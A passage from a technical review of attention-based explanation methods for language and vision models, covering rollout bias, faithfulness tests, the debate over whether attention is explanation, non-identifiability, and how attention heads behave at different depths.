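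Models that generate text raise a separate difficulty because their mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which biases rollout towards the start of the sequence. If the second of two tokens always divides its attention evenly between them, it keeps 75 per cent of its own content at each layer once the residual is included. After twelve layers, rollout assigns $0.75^{12}$, about 3 per cent, to the second token and 97 per cent to the first, whatever the words are. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can see. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative model that takes images and text, and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, which may also come from the mask. Because the bias can appear at either end of the sequence, it is hard to correct afterwards without knowing how the implementation combined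 the positions.

The plain rollout product is undefined for image models that merge patches between layers or restrict attention to windows. Relevance propagation can handle these models if someone derives a rule for each new operation, as *HiLRP* (2026) does for patch merging and shifted windows. Even for standard transformers, the rules may be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) shows that earlier versions of the method violate conservation because they ignore how the model encodes token positions.

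Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that authors should report them together with the heat map. For the methods above, these are the assumptions that a new depth or architecture is most likely to upset:

| Method | Layers it reads | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | one, usually the last | each position still stands for its own token; averaged heads matter equally |
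| Grad-CAM on attention | the last | each position still stands for its own patch; one weight per head is enough |
| Rollout | all | equal residual share; equal heads; values and feed-forward blocks can be ignored |
| Attention flow | all | the same as rollout, with weights as capacities |
| Gradient-weighted attention | all | evidence against the class can be dropped; gradient size sets a sensible residual share |
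| Norm-based weights | each separately, or all through rollout | length measures contribution; feed-forward blocks can be ignored |
| ALTI | all | mixing is never negative; feed-forward blocks can be ignored |
| Value Zeroing | each separately, or all through rollout | tokens do not duplicate one another; later layers read mixed vectors in proportion |
| AttnLRP | all, with feed-forward blocks | every operation has a suitable rule; products split evenly |

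## Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction

Two of these methods can give different maps for the same prediction, and a single method can give different maps before and after the model is retrained. To assess the maps, researchers can either measure how closely two of them agree, or change the input or the weights and check whether the model responds as a map implies. Researchers have used both kinds of test to argue over whether attention counts as explanation, and much of their disagreement is about what each test can establish.

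### Measuring agreement between two maps

Suppose that two methods score the five words of "the film is very dull":

| Word | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| very | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| is | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both maps give half of the total to "dull", but they rank the other four words in opposite orders. The common measures of agreement give very different results for this pair:

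- Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the order of every pair of words. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five words make ten pairs. The maps agree on the four pairs that include "dull" and disagree on the other six, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.
- Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it equals $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words. The differences here are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.
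- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring words that the maps have in common. It is 100 per cent for k = 1 and 50 per cent for k = 2.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the weights instead of the ranks:

$$\text{JSD}(A,B)=\tfrac12\sum_i A_i\ln\frac{A_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i B_i\ln\frac{B_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(A+B)$$

JSD is 0 for identical maps and ln 2, about 0.69, for maps that share no words. Here it is 0.05, so by this measure the maps are nearly the same.

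Rank correlation penalizes a swap between low-weight words such as "is" and "the" as much as a swap between the top two words. In a long text, where most words have tiny weights, such swaps can dominate the result. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), by contrast, can miss differences among low-weight words. If two attention maps both give 0.9 of their weight to the separator token, their JSD can't exceed 0.07, however differently they rank the actual words.

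### Measuring faithfulness

A faithfulness test uses the model as well as the attention map. The simplest test is leave-one-out, which removes one token and records how much the output score falls. You et al. use it as their reference because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, although it requires one model run per token. Like Value Zeroing, it can miss tokens that duplicate each other, such as the two adjectives in "a dull, lifeless film".

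Deletion tests remove tokens cumulatively, starting with the one the attention map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the prediction score should fall quickly, and it should fall more slowly when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add the highest-ranked tokens first, which should make the score rise quickly.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the effect of the top-ranked tokens as a group. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when those tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when they are the only input. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the whole sentence, 0.40 without "dull" and 0.85 for "dull" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

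All these tests depend on how one removes a token. One can delete it, hide it from attention or replace it with a placeholder, and each option can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Some of the drop in confidence may then come from the unusual input rather than the missing token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, average their results over all three options. This makes the results less dependent on any one option, but the inputs may still be unlike the training data.

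### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer that combined the word vectors into one vector for the classifier. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions.

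Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the average τ was about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out. On full reviews from the film site IMDb, the figures were 0.37 and about 0.30, and on newsgroup posts none was above 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words could lower τ, but point out that this should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

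Replacing the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately raised the correlation between attention and gradients to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on IMDb. So the attention mechanism itself may not be the main problem. In a BiLSTM, as in the later layers of a transformer, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from other words.

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, kept everything else fixed and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small in many texts, even where one word had originally received most of the attention. For the negative review with high attention on "waste", it was 0.006. The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where shuffling considerably changed the prediction for records that the model classed as positive, probably because a few words in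 those records are decisive.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the JSD between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, a firmly negative rating. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the verdict.

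Jain and Wallace's adversarial attention weights are good evidence against reading an attention map as a ranking of words by their effect on the prediction. They are weaker evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on attention weights at all, because if the recurrent network has copied the signal for a negative prediction into every position, the classifier will receive it whichever positions are weighted most. Jain and Wallace also concede that the model's own attention parameters might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several adequate explanations.

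### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith applied a lower standard, testing only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. Most of the results they discuss in detail come from hierarchical networks, which attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They set a weight in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the classifier.

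Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. But the two removals often changed the output by almost the same amount, even when the weights differed by 0.4. Across four datasets, removing the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, although these networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. Part of the reason is that texts can repeat the same evidence. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

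A single removal reveals little in such cases, so Serrano and Smith also removed items from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

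In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which matches Jain and Wallace's result for the layer that processes words separately. Both studies suggest that attention becomes a worse guide to importance the more the model has mixed its tokens beforehand. This would make last-layer attention maps in transformers especially unreliable.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

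Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They object that Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the component that computes them, even though the model learned both together. They also object to searching for separate adversarial weights for every text. An average IMDb review in their data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same result. The existence of another explanation also does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent models with binary classification tasks.

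The first test retrains the model with equal attention weights for all words. On news articles this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On SST it fell from 0.831 to 0.822, on IMDb from 0.902 to 0.879, and on the diabetes task from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that a task on which attention adds nothing can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions, and they dropped two news datasets for this reason. However, the equal-weight model is trained separately and can learn to compensate, so its good score doesn't show that the original model didn't use its attention weights.

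The second test trains eight models with different random seeds to measure how much attention varies without an adversary. The attention weights changed little on SST. For negative cases in the diabetes task, they varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's adversarial differences look less impressive.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. Weights that contain real information about the words should help this network. The fourth test provides one of those sources. It trains a complete adversarial model $a$ to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away:

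$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities $\hat y$. KL measures how far apart their attention weights $\alpha$ are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors a larger distance. One set of parameters must now work for every text, which is far more restrictive than a separate search for each text.

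Adversaries still existed. On IMDb, one reached an average JSD of 0.405 from the original attention with an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original model's. On SST another reached 0.514 with an F1 score of 0.823. But their weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, as its F1 scores show:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
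| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights gave poor results except on Anaemia, probably because they stayed closer to the original weights there. Helping the simple network doesn't show that the original weights are faithful, because a hand-made list of emotional adjectives might also help it without describing how any recurrent model works.

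Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the earlier experiments do not rule out attention as explanation, but they accept that adversarial weights should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. How easily adversarial weights can be found may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to inference between sentences, and the method failed to produce different attention weights on those tasks.

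### Repeating the comparison on a transformer

All these experiments used models with one or two attention layers on top of an encoder, mostly a recurrent one. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the rank-correlation test on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each of five datasets, they trained three copies of each model with different seeds and explained 500 test examples per copy. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT.

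They compared rollout with five methods that don't use attention weights as scores. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for those two inputs. Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values using Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP does so using DeepLIFT.

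Attention rollout agreed poorly with all the other methods, with an average τ between 0.05 and 0.27, but those methods mostly disagreed with one another too. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, yet their τ on DistilBERT was only 0.04 to 0.18. On SST, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 for the BiLSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT. When the methods used as the standard disagree this much, poor agreement with them is weak evidence about attention in particular, so the rollout result only weakly supports extending Jain and Wallace's finding to transformers.

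Some of the disagreement also comes from using τ to measure it. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", almost every method highlighted "technically", but the average τ was 0.01. As in the five-word example, the maps shared a top word and ranked the other words differently.

Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. They are right to object to rank correlation as a test of faithfulness, although it remains a reasonable way to check whether a method gives the same ranking twice. Their alternative, having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, is less convincing because it tests plausibility instead of faithfulness.

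### Why different weights can give the same output

The adversarial weights above came from searches and training runs. For transformers, *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves, using only linear algebra, that alternative weights must exist whenever the input is long enough.

Take one row $a$ of a head's attention matrix, with one weight for each of $n$ tokens. The head multiplies $a$ by a matrix $T$, which has a row for each token and contains the value vectors after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The value vectors have $d_v$ components, so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are combinations of others, and there are nonzero vectors $u$ for which $uT=0$. Adding such a vector to the weights leaves the head's output unchanged:

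$$(a+u)T=aT+uT=aT$$

These vectors form a space of at least $n-d_v$ dimensions. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the components of $u$ must sum to 0, which can remove one more dimension. The weights can therefore change in at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions without affecting the output. For an input of 512 tokens and heads of 64 dimensions, as in BERT-base, that is at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 directions for every row. The weights must also stay nonnegative, but softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is always possible.

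For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional values of 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights keeps their sum the same, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and keeps the output the same, because 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore also give an output of 2, as do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The middle token's weight can be anything from 0 to 1 without affecting anything the model computes afterwards.

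Non-identifiability matters more for longer inputs. A base-size vision transformer with 197 tokens and heads of 64 dimensions has at least 132 free directions per row. A 19-word sentence from a film review usually has none, because its value vectors can all be linearly independent. So non-identifiability cannot explain why attention does badly on short sentences.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* proposes effective attention, which subtracts from each row of the attention matrix the part that $T$ maps to zero. In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as the input gets longer. In the middle layers, the separator token receives a large share of raw attention, most of which disappears in the effective weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that attention to the separator does little in those layers. Effective weights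 can be negative and need not sum to 1.

### Whether a trained head could use those weights

The proof treats the weights in a row as free numbers, but a transformer computes them from queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same objection to detached weights in a different model. Counting dimensions partly supports it. With the keys fixed, a head in BERT-base computes all 512 scores in a row from a query of 64 numbers. Keeping the head's output the same imposes up to 64 conditions on that query, so in general any alternative sets of weights are isolated, whereas free weights could vary continuously in 447 directions.

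But this count doesn't imply that attention maps will stay the same after retraining, which changes the key matrix and the values as well as the queries. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries are direct evidence that training can produce very different attention with almost the same predictions, at least in recurrent models. Normal transformer training has no objective that pushes attention away from another model's, so the adversaries indicate what is possible but don't measure how much attention differs between ordinary training runs.

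In another reply, *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) accept the ambiguity and try to remove it. They modify effective attention so that each row still sums to 1, and call the result efficient attention. For given value vectors, all rows of weights that produce the same output have the same efficient attention. In the three-token example, every row of weights with an output of 2 becomes (0.33, 0.33, 0.33).

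This gives a unique answer, but the answer is the same whether the head spread its attention or put all of it on the middle token, so it no longer shows where the head attended. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, which is false because weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 in the same example become 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Their experiments confirm that efficient weights preserve the model's predictions, as the algebra implies, but were run on Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler architecture rather than a full transformer.

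### Tokens that lower the score

Jain and Wallace's correlations use the size of a token's effect but not its direction. Liu and colleagues designed the faithfulness violation test to check the direction. The test removes the token whose explanation weight is largest in absolute value. If that weight is positive but the model becomes more confident in its prediction without the token, the test counts a violation, because the positive weight wrongly marks the token as evidence for the prediction.

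They applied the test to nine explanation methods on six tasks. Two of the models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, are transformers that answer questions about images and receive regions of the image as tokens. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and for versions that multiply it by its gradient, by the gradient's size or by the gradient's sign:

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
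|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In four out of ten cases on the image task, the token with the most attention had lowered the model's confidence in its answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention weights always being positive, so they cannot show that a token counts against the prediction. This is only part of the reason, because multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient keeps them positive yet reduces these violations about as much as adding the sign does, and considerably more on AG News. Raw attention also seems to be highest on tokens with little influence, whose small effects can easily be positive or negative.

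Other faithfulness measures do not detect these violations. On LXMERT, sufficiency scores for raw attention were almost the same for examples with and without violations. Sufficiency averages over many tokens, so it can hide an error in the most prominent one. For nearly all explanation methods, the share of violations also tended to rise as Liu and colleagues added layers to recurrent and convolutional models. A method that passes the test on a shallow network may therefore fail it on a deeper one.

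### When faithfulness tests disagree

More elaborate explanation methods don't necessarily agree better with leave-one-out scores. You et al. fine-tuned BERT-base on SST and IMDb and measured how well several methods correlated with those scores. They also ran deletion tests. The deletion score below is the result of removing the lowest-ranked tokens first minus the result of removing the highest-ranked first, so higher is better.

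| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDb | Deletion score, SST | Same, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Rollout's scores are almost unrelated to the effect of removing single words (leave-one-out). AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through the attention weights, matches leave-one-out better but still poorly. CP-LRP, which holds those weights constant, matches it much more closely on SST.

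You and colleagues trace part of the gap to the softmax. When all the scores in a row are equal, softmax still produces equal positive weights, and AttnLRP can spread relevance evenly over tokens that contribute nothing. AttnLRP also approximates softmax with a straight line around the current scores, which describes small changes well but can miss the large effect of removing a token. Bypassing the softmax rule in one layer at a time improved the correlation on SST most around layers 6 and 10.

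On IMDb, AttnLRP's deletion score is twice that of leave-one-out, even though leave-one-out is the reference for another faithfulness test. Much of this gap is probably because long reviews often repeat their verdict. Leave-one-out gives a low score to a word whose message occurs elsewhere, whereas a deletion test eventually removes the repetitions as well. Whether one explanation method is more faithful than another therefore depends on the test, and two studies that use different tests could rank the same methods differently without either making a mistake.

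### Comparison with a random network

Faithfulness scores also need a baseline. A saliency map may look reasonable because of the input or the method, regardless of what the model has learned. A random-network control tests for this by computing maps for the same inputs on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If these maps are nearly the same as the originals, the originals are not evidence of what the model learned in training.

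*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses appeared to find meaningful activity in a dead salmon. It argues that interpretability tools such as saliency methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, and that researchers should test explanations statistically against explicit alternatives.

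Attention rollout can mislead because it is biased towards early tokens in text-generating models. A network with small random weights divides its attention almost evenly among the tokens it can see, so its rollout map favours the first word of any text. A trained model could produce the same map, and someone who saw only that map might conclude that the model had learned to rely on the first word.

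Passing the control is a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely between the random and trained networks and still rank the tokens wrongly. A method can reasonably produce a map for a random network, since that network's outputs also have causes, but it fails the control if that map is nearly the same as the one for the trained network.

### Reproducible and faithful are separate properties

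You and colleagues provide an unusually clear example of a reproducible explanation that fails a faithfulness test. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for their two linear-attention networks, small image classifiers that differ only in the order of multiplication. But those maps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so they tended to rank pixels in the opposite order. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and almost none with leave-one-out.

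Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights on SST were surprisingly stable when they retrained the model with different random seeds. Yet equal weights gave almost the same accuracy, and an adversarially trained model could make almost the same predictions as the original with very different attention weights. Stability across seeds may mean that training reliably finds the same attention pattern, even when that pattern matters little for the task.

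Faithful explanations can also fail to reproduce, because refits of a model may reach the same answer in different ways. If one refit relies on "dull" to classify "a dull, lifeless film" and another relies on "lifeless", leave-one-out correctly gives the words different importance scores in each refit.

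## What attention weights carry at each layer of a language model

An attention weight applies to a vector that represents a single word only in layer 1. From layer 2 on, the vector at each position already mixes in information from other words. A weight of 0.6 on "dull" therefore gives less information about the word itself in deeper layers.

### How far tokens have mixed

*Hidden token attribution*, which *On Identifiability in Transformers* introduces, measures how strongly the vector at one position would respond to a small change in each input token:

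$$c_{ij}^{(l)}=\frac{\|\partial e_j^{(l)}/\partial x_i\|}{\sum_k\|\partial e_j^{(l)}/\partial x_k\|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and $e_j^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$. The shares for each position add up to 1. These are the results for BERT-base on 408 short texts, which averaged 58 tokens:

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
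|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | none |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After layer 12, nearly 90 per cent of a typical position's sensitivity is to other words. The position is still unusually sensitive to its own word, since an even spread of sensitivity over 58 tokens would give each one about 1.7 per cent. At every depth, most of the sensitivity to other words is to close neighbours, although tokens more than ten positions away matter more in later layers than in earlier ones.

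The original word can also be recovered from the vector at its position. After the last layer, a learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest input vector identified the right token at 93 per cent of positions. Printing a late-layer weight next to the word "dull" therefore labels the position correctly, but it leaves out most of what shaped the vector there.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that only 18.8 per cent of each new vector in BERT-base comes from other tokens, which seems hard to reconcile with these shares. Part of the gap arises because contributions from other tokens compound across layers. A position that kept 81.2 per cent of its own content at each of twelve layers would end up with $0.812^{12}$, or about 8 per cent, close to the 10.7 per cent above. After a single layer, however, the same reasoning gives about 81 per cent, while hidden token attribution gives 30.6.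 Hidden token attribution uses gradients, which measure sensitivity, while Kobayashi and colleagues use vector lengths, which measure size. The downward trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. Ferrando and colleagues think the strong residual connection partly explains why the original words stay recoverable.

The information in a late-layer vector also depends on how the model was trained. Mondal and Jagtap summarise work by Voita and colleagues, who found that models trained to fill in hidden words, like BERT, gather context in the early layers, losing some information about token identity, and then rebuild that identity in the final layers. Models trained to predict the next word lose information about the past as they form the prediction. In such a model, the last-layer vector at "dull" may therefore be mostly a guess about the word after "dull".

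Attention weights are also a poor guide to which words a position draws on within a single layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested this on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" hidden, only "pictures" shows that the verb must be plural. BERT chose the right form 96 per cent of the time, so it must have been using such cue words. Yet the attention weights from the hidden word's position always did worse than random scores at identifying the cue. They can do worse than random because they concentrate on tokens with little content. Scaling the attention weights by the length of the value vectors improved the results considerably, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of removing a token's value vector, did better still across all layers.

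### What heads do at different depths

Clark and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT is the classic account of how attention heads change with depth. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention broadly over the text, and others attend mostly to the previous or next token. Certain heads closely match grammatical relations, such as those linking verbs with their direct objects or nouns with their determiners. Averaged over heads, the class token receives the most attention in early layers, the separator in middle layers, and full stops and commas in deep layers.

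The last of these patterns may matter less than it appears to. *On Identifiability in Transformers* recomputed the averages with effective attention, which leaves out the part of the weights that cannot affect a head's output. The peaks on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 and on the separator in the middle layers both disappeared. Raw attention can therefore show a clear, repeatable change with depth that makes no difference to what the model computes.

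In models that generate text, the best-understood heads are *induction heads*, which continue a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The head attends from the second "Mrs" back to "Okafor" and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This takes two layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector at "Okafor" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
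2. The induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches that record and copies "Okafor" forward.

A map of the induction head's attention weights correctly highlights "Okafor" as the token the head read from, but it doesn't show that the match depended on information from the first "Mrs".

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic for studying attention heads across a wide range of text. In the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One of these heads attends from the end of "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Its query contains information about the vowel sound, which matches a record of the same sound at the line break, even though "gleam" does not appear earlier in the poem. The head then copies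 the line break forward, as a literal induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". A search for literal repetition would miss much of this behaviour, and more of it in the middle layers than in the early ones.

### One task and the full range of text

Researchers often name an attention head after what it does on the task where they found it. HeadVis tests these names by collecting the passages on which a head is most active, regardless of subject. It also breaks attention scores down into *features*, which are directions in the model's vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts.

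Earlier work studied one early-layer head in Haiku 3.5 because it helps count the width of a line, attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the same head also does two unrelated things: it connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. Even a name that covered all three would have been incomplete, because when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the example passages nor the feature analysis had revealed this limit.

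Another head was known for picking the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most contained such a question. It seems to attend to any content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, which could also be a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced.

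A third head, in the middle layers, shows that the attention weight on a word can reflect information from elsewhere in the text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, this head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head responded to the contrast between the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08, while replacing it with other African countries gave a median weight of 0.27.

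Before tracing this example, Luger and colleagues had tested the head on 185 generated sentences, each of which lists five cities as belonging to a country when one of them does not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's behaviour was much less consistent on ordinary text, where many of its strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, so the generated sentences alone might mislead someone into concluding that the head detects errors in lists.

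Four hand-picked heads in one model can't show how common such mismatches are. But the mismatches matter for anyone trying to replicate a finding about a head, because its role can seem to disappear on a new dataset even if the model has not changed. Researchers can now use the tool to look for similar cases in 37 models and more than 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of language models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

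### Which layers find the passage behind an answer

People often look at attention in a current language model to learn which part of a long document an answer came from. The last layer is usually not the best one for this.

In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) gave language models multi-step questions along with paragraphs containing the evidence. They scored each paragraph by the largest attention weight, averaged over heads, from any question token to any token in the paragraph. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only certain layers ranked the right paragraph highly, and most of these were in the second half of the model. Earlier layers scored the paragraph needed for the first step higher, while later layers gave higher scores to the paragraphs needed for steps that depended on the first.

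To answer "What was the population of Chicago when the Great Fire happened?", for example, a model must first find the year of the fire. Fu and colleagues observe that such background facts get little attention in the layers that are best at finding the answer, because earlier layers have already moved those facts into other vectors. A map from the single best layer can therefore omit a passage that the answer depends on. To retrieve such passages, Fu and colleagues rank the people, places and other entities in the document by the average score of the sentences that mention them, then add every paragraph that mentions a top-ranked entity.

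Other models give somewhat different locations:

- *AttnComp* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, certain heads in the middle layers give relevant evidence the most weight, and that heads in the lower and upper layers focus on it less.
- Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, used the eight best heads of each layer in Qwen3-Embedding-4B to find the next document in a chain of evidence. Recall was low in layers 5 to 13, peaked at layer 24 and dropped at the last layer, 36. (The paper counts from 0 and calls the peak layer 23.) This model turns text into vectors for searching and does not generate answers.
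- Fu and colleagues cite a study by Ye and colleagues in which even the last layer of Qwen-2 was good at finding relevant tokens.

Together these results favour the middle and later layers over the early ones, but they don't identify a layer number that applies across models. Fu and colleagues average over all heads, while Song and colleagues choose the best eight, so part of the apparent difference between models may come from the scoring method.

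Even in a good layer, the weight on a passage depends on how much other text is present. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, 2026) trained a version of Qwen3-0.6B to identify the relevant document among as many as 10,000 in its input (about a million tokens). As the collection grew, the model's accuracy collapsed, and the relevant document's share of the attention output in layer 20 (numbered 19 in the paper, which counts from 0) fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

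The softmax spreads attention more thinly as the number of documents grows. Suppose the relevant document has an exponentiated score of 100 and every other document has a score of 1. Among 100 others, it gets 100/200, or half, of the attention. Among 10,000 others, it gets 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent, although it still ranks first. Gollapudi and colleagues found that individual heads continued to rank the right document first more often than the model's answer identified it, though this signal also weakened. The ranking of passages in an attention map is therefore more likely than the weights to stay the same when the input length changes, and a fixed cut-off such as "all passages above 0.1" would be a poor choice.

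An attention map that disagrees with the model's own citations is not necessarily wrong, because the citations may not show where the answer came from. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions with a relevant or an irrelevant document and swapped internal vectors between the two runs to see which ones controlled whether the model added a citation. Many attention heads in layers 11 to 21 contributed, and corrupting a single head in layer 16 removed more than 60 per cent of the effect. (The paper numbers these layers 10 to 20 and 15.) The process began in the early layers with a much simpler signal, which marked a name such as "Uganda" as occurring in both the question and the document. The model might therefore cite a document because the names match, even if it recalled the answer from training.

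### Why attention collects on a few tokens

*AttnComp* also found that attention to the first token of the context rises as the rest of the context becomes less relevant. The first token is an example of an *attention sink*, a token that draws a large share of attention though it contributes little content. Sinks, which also include the separator token in BERT, arise in several steps.

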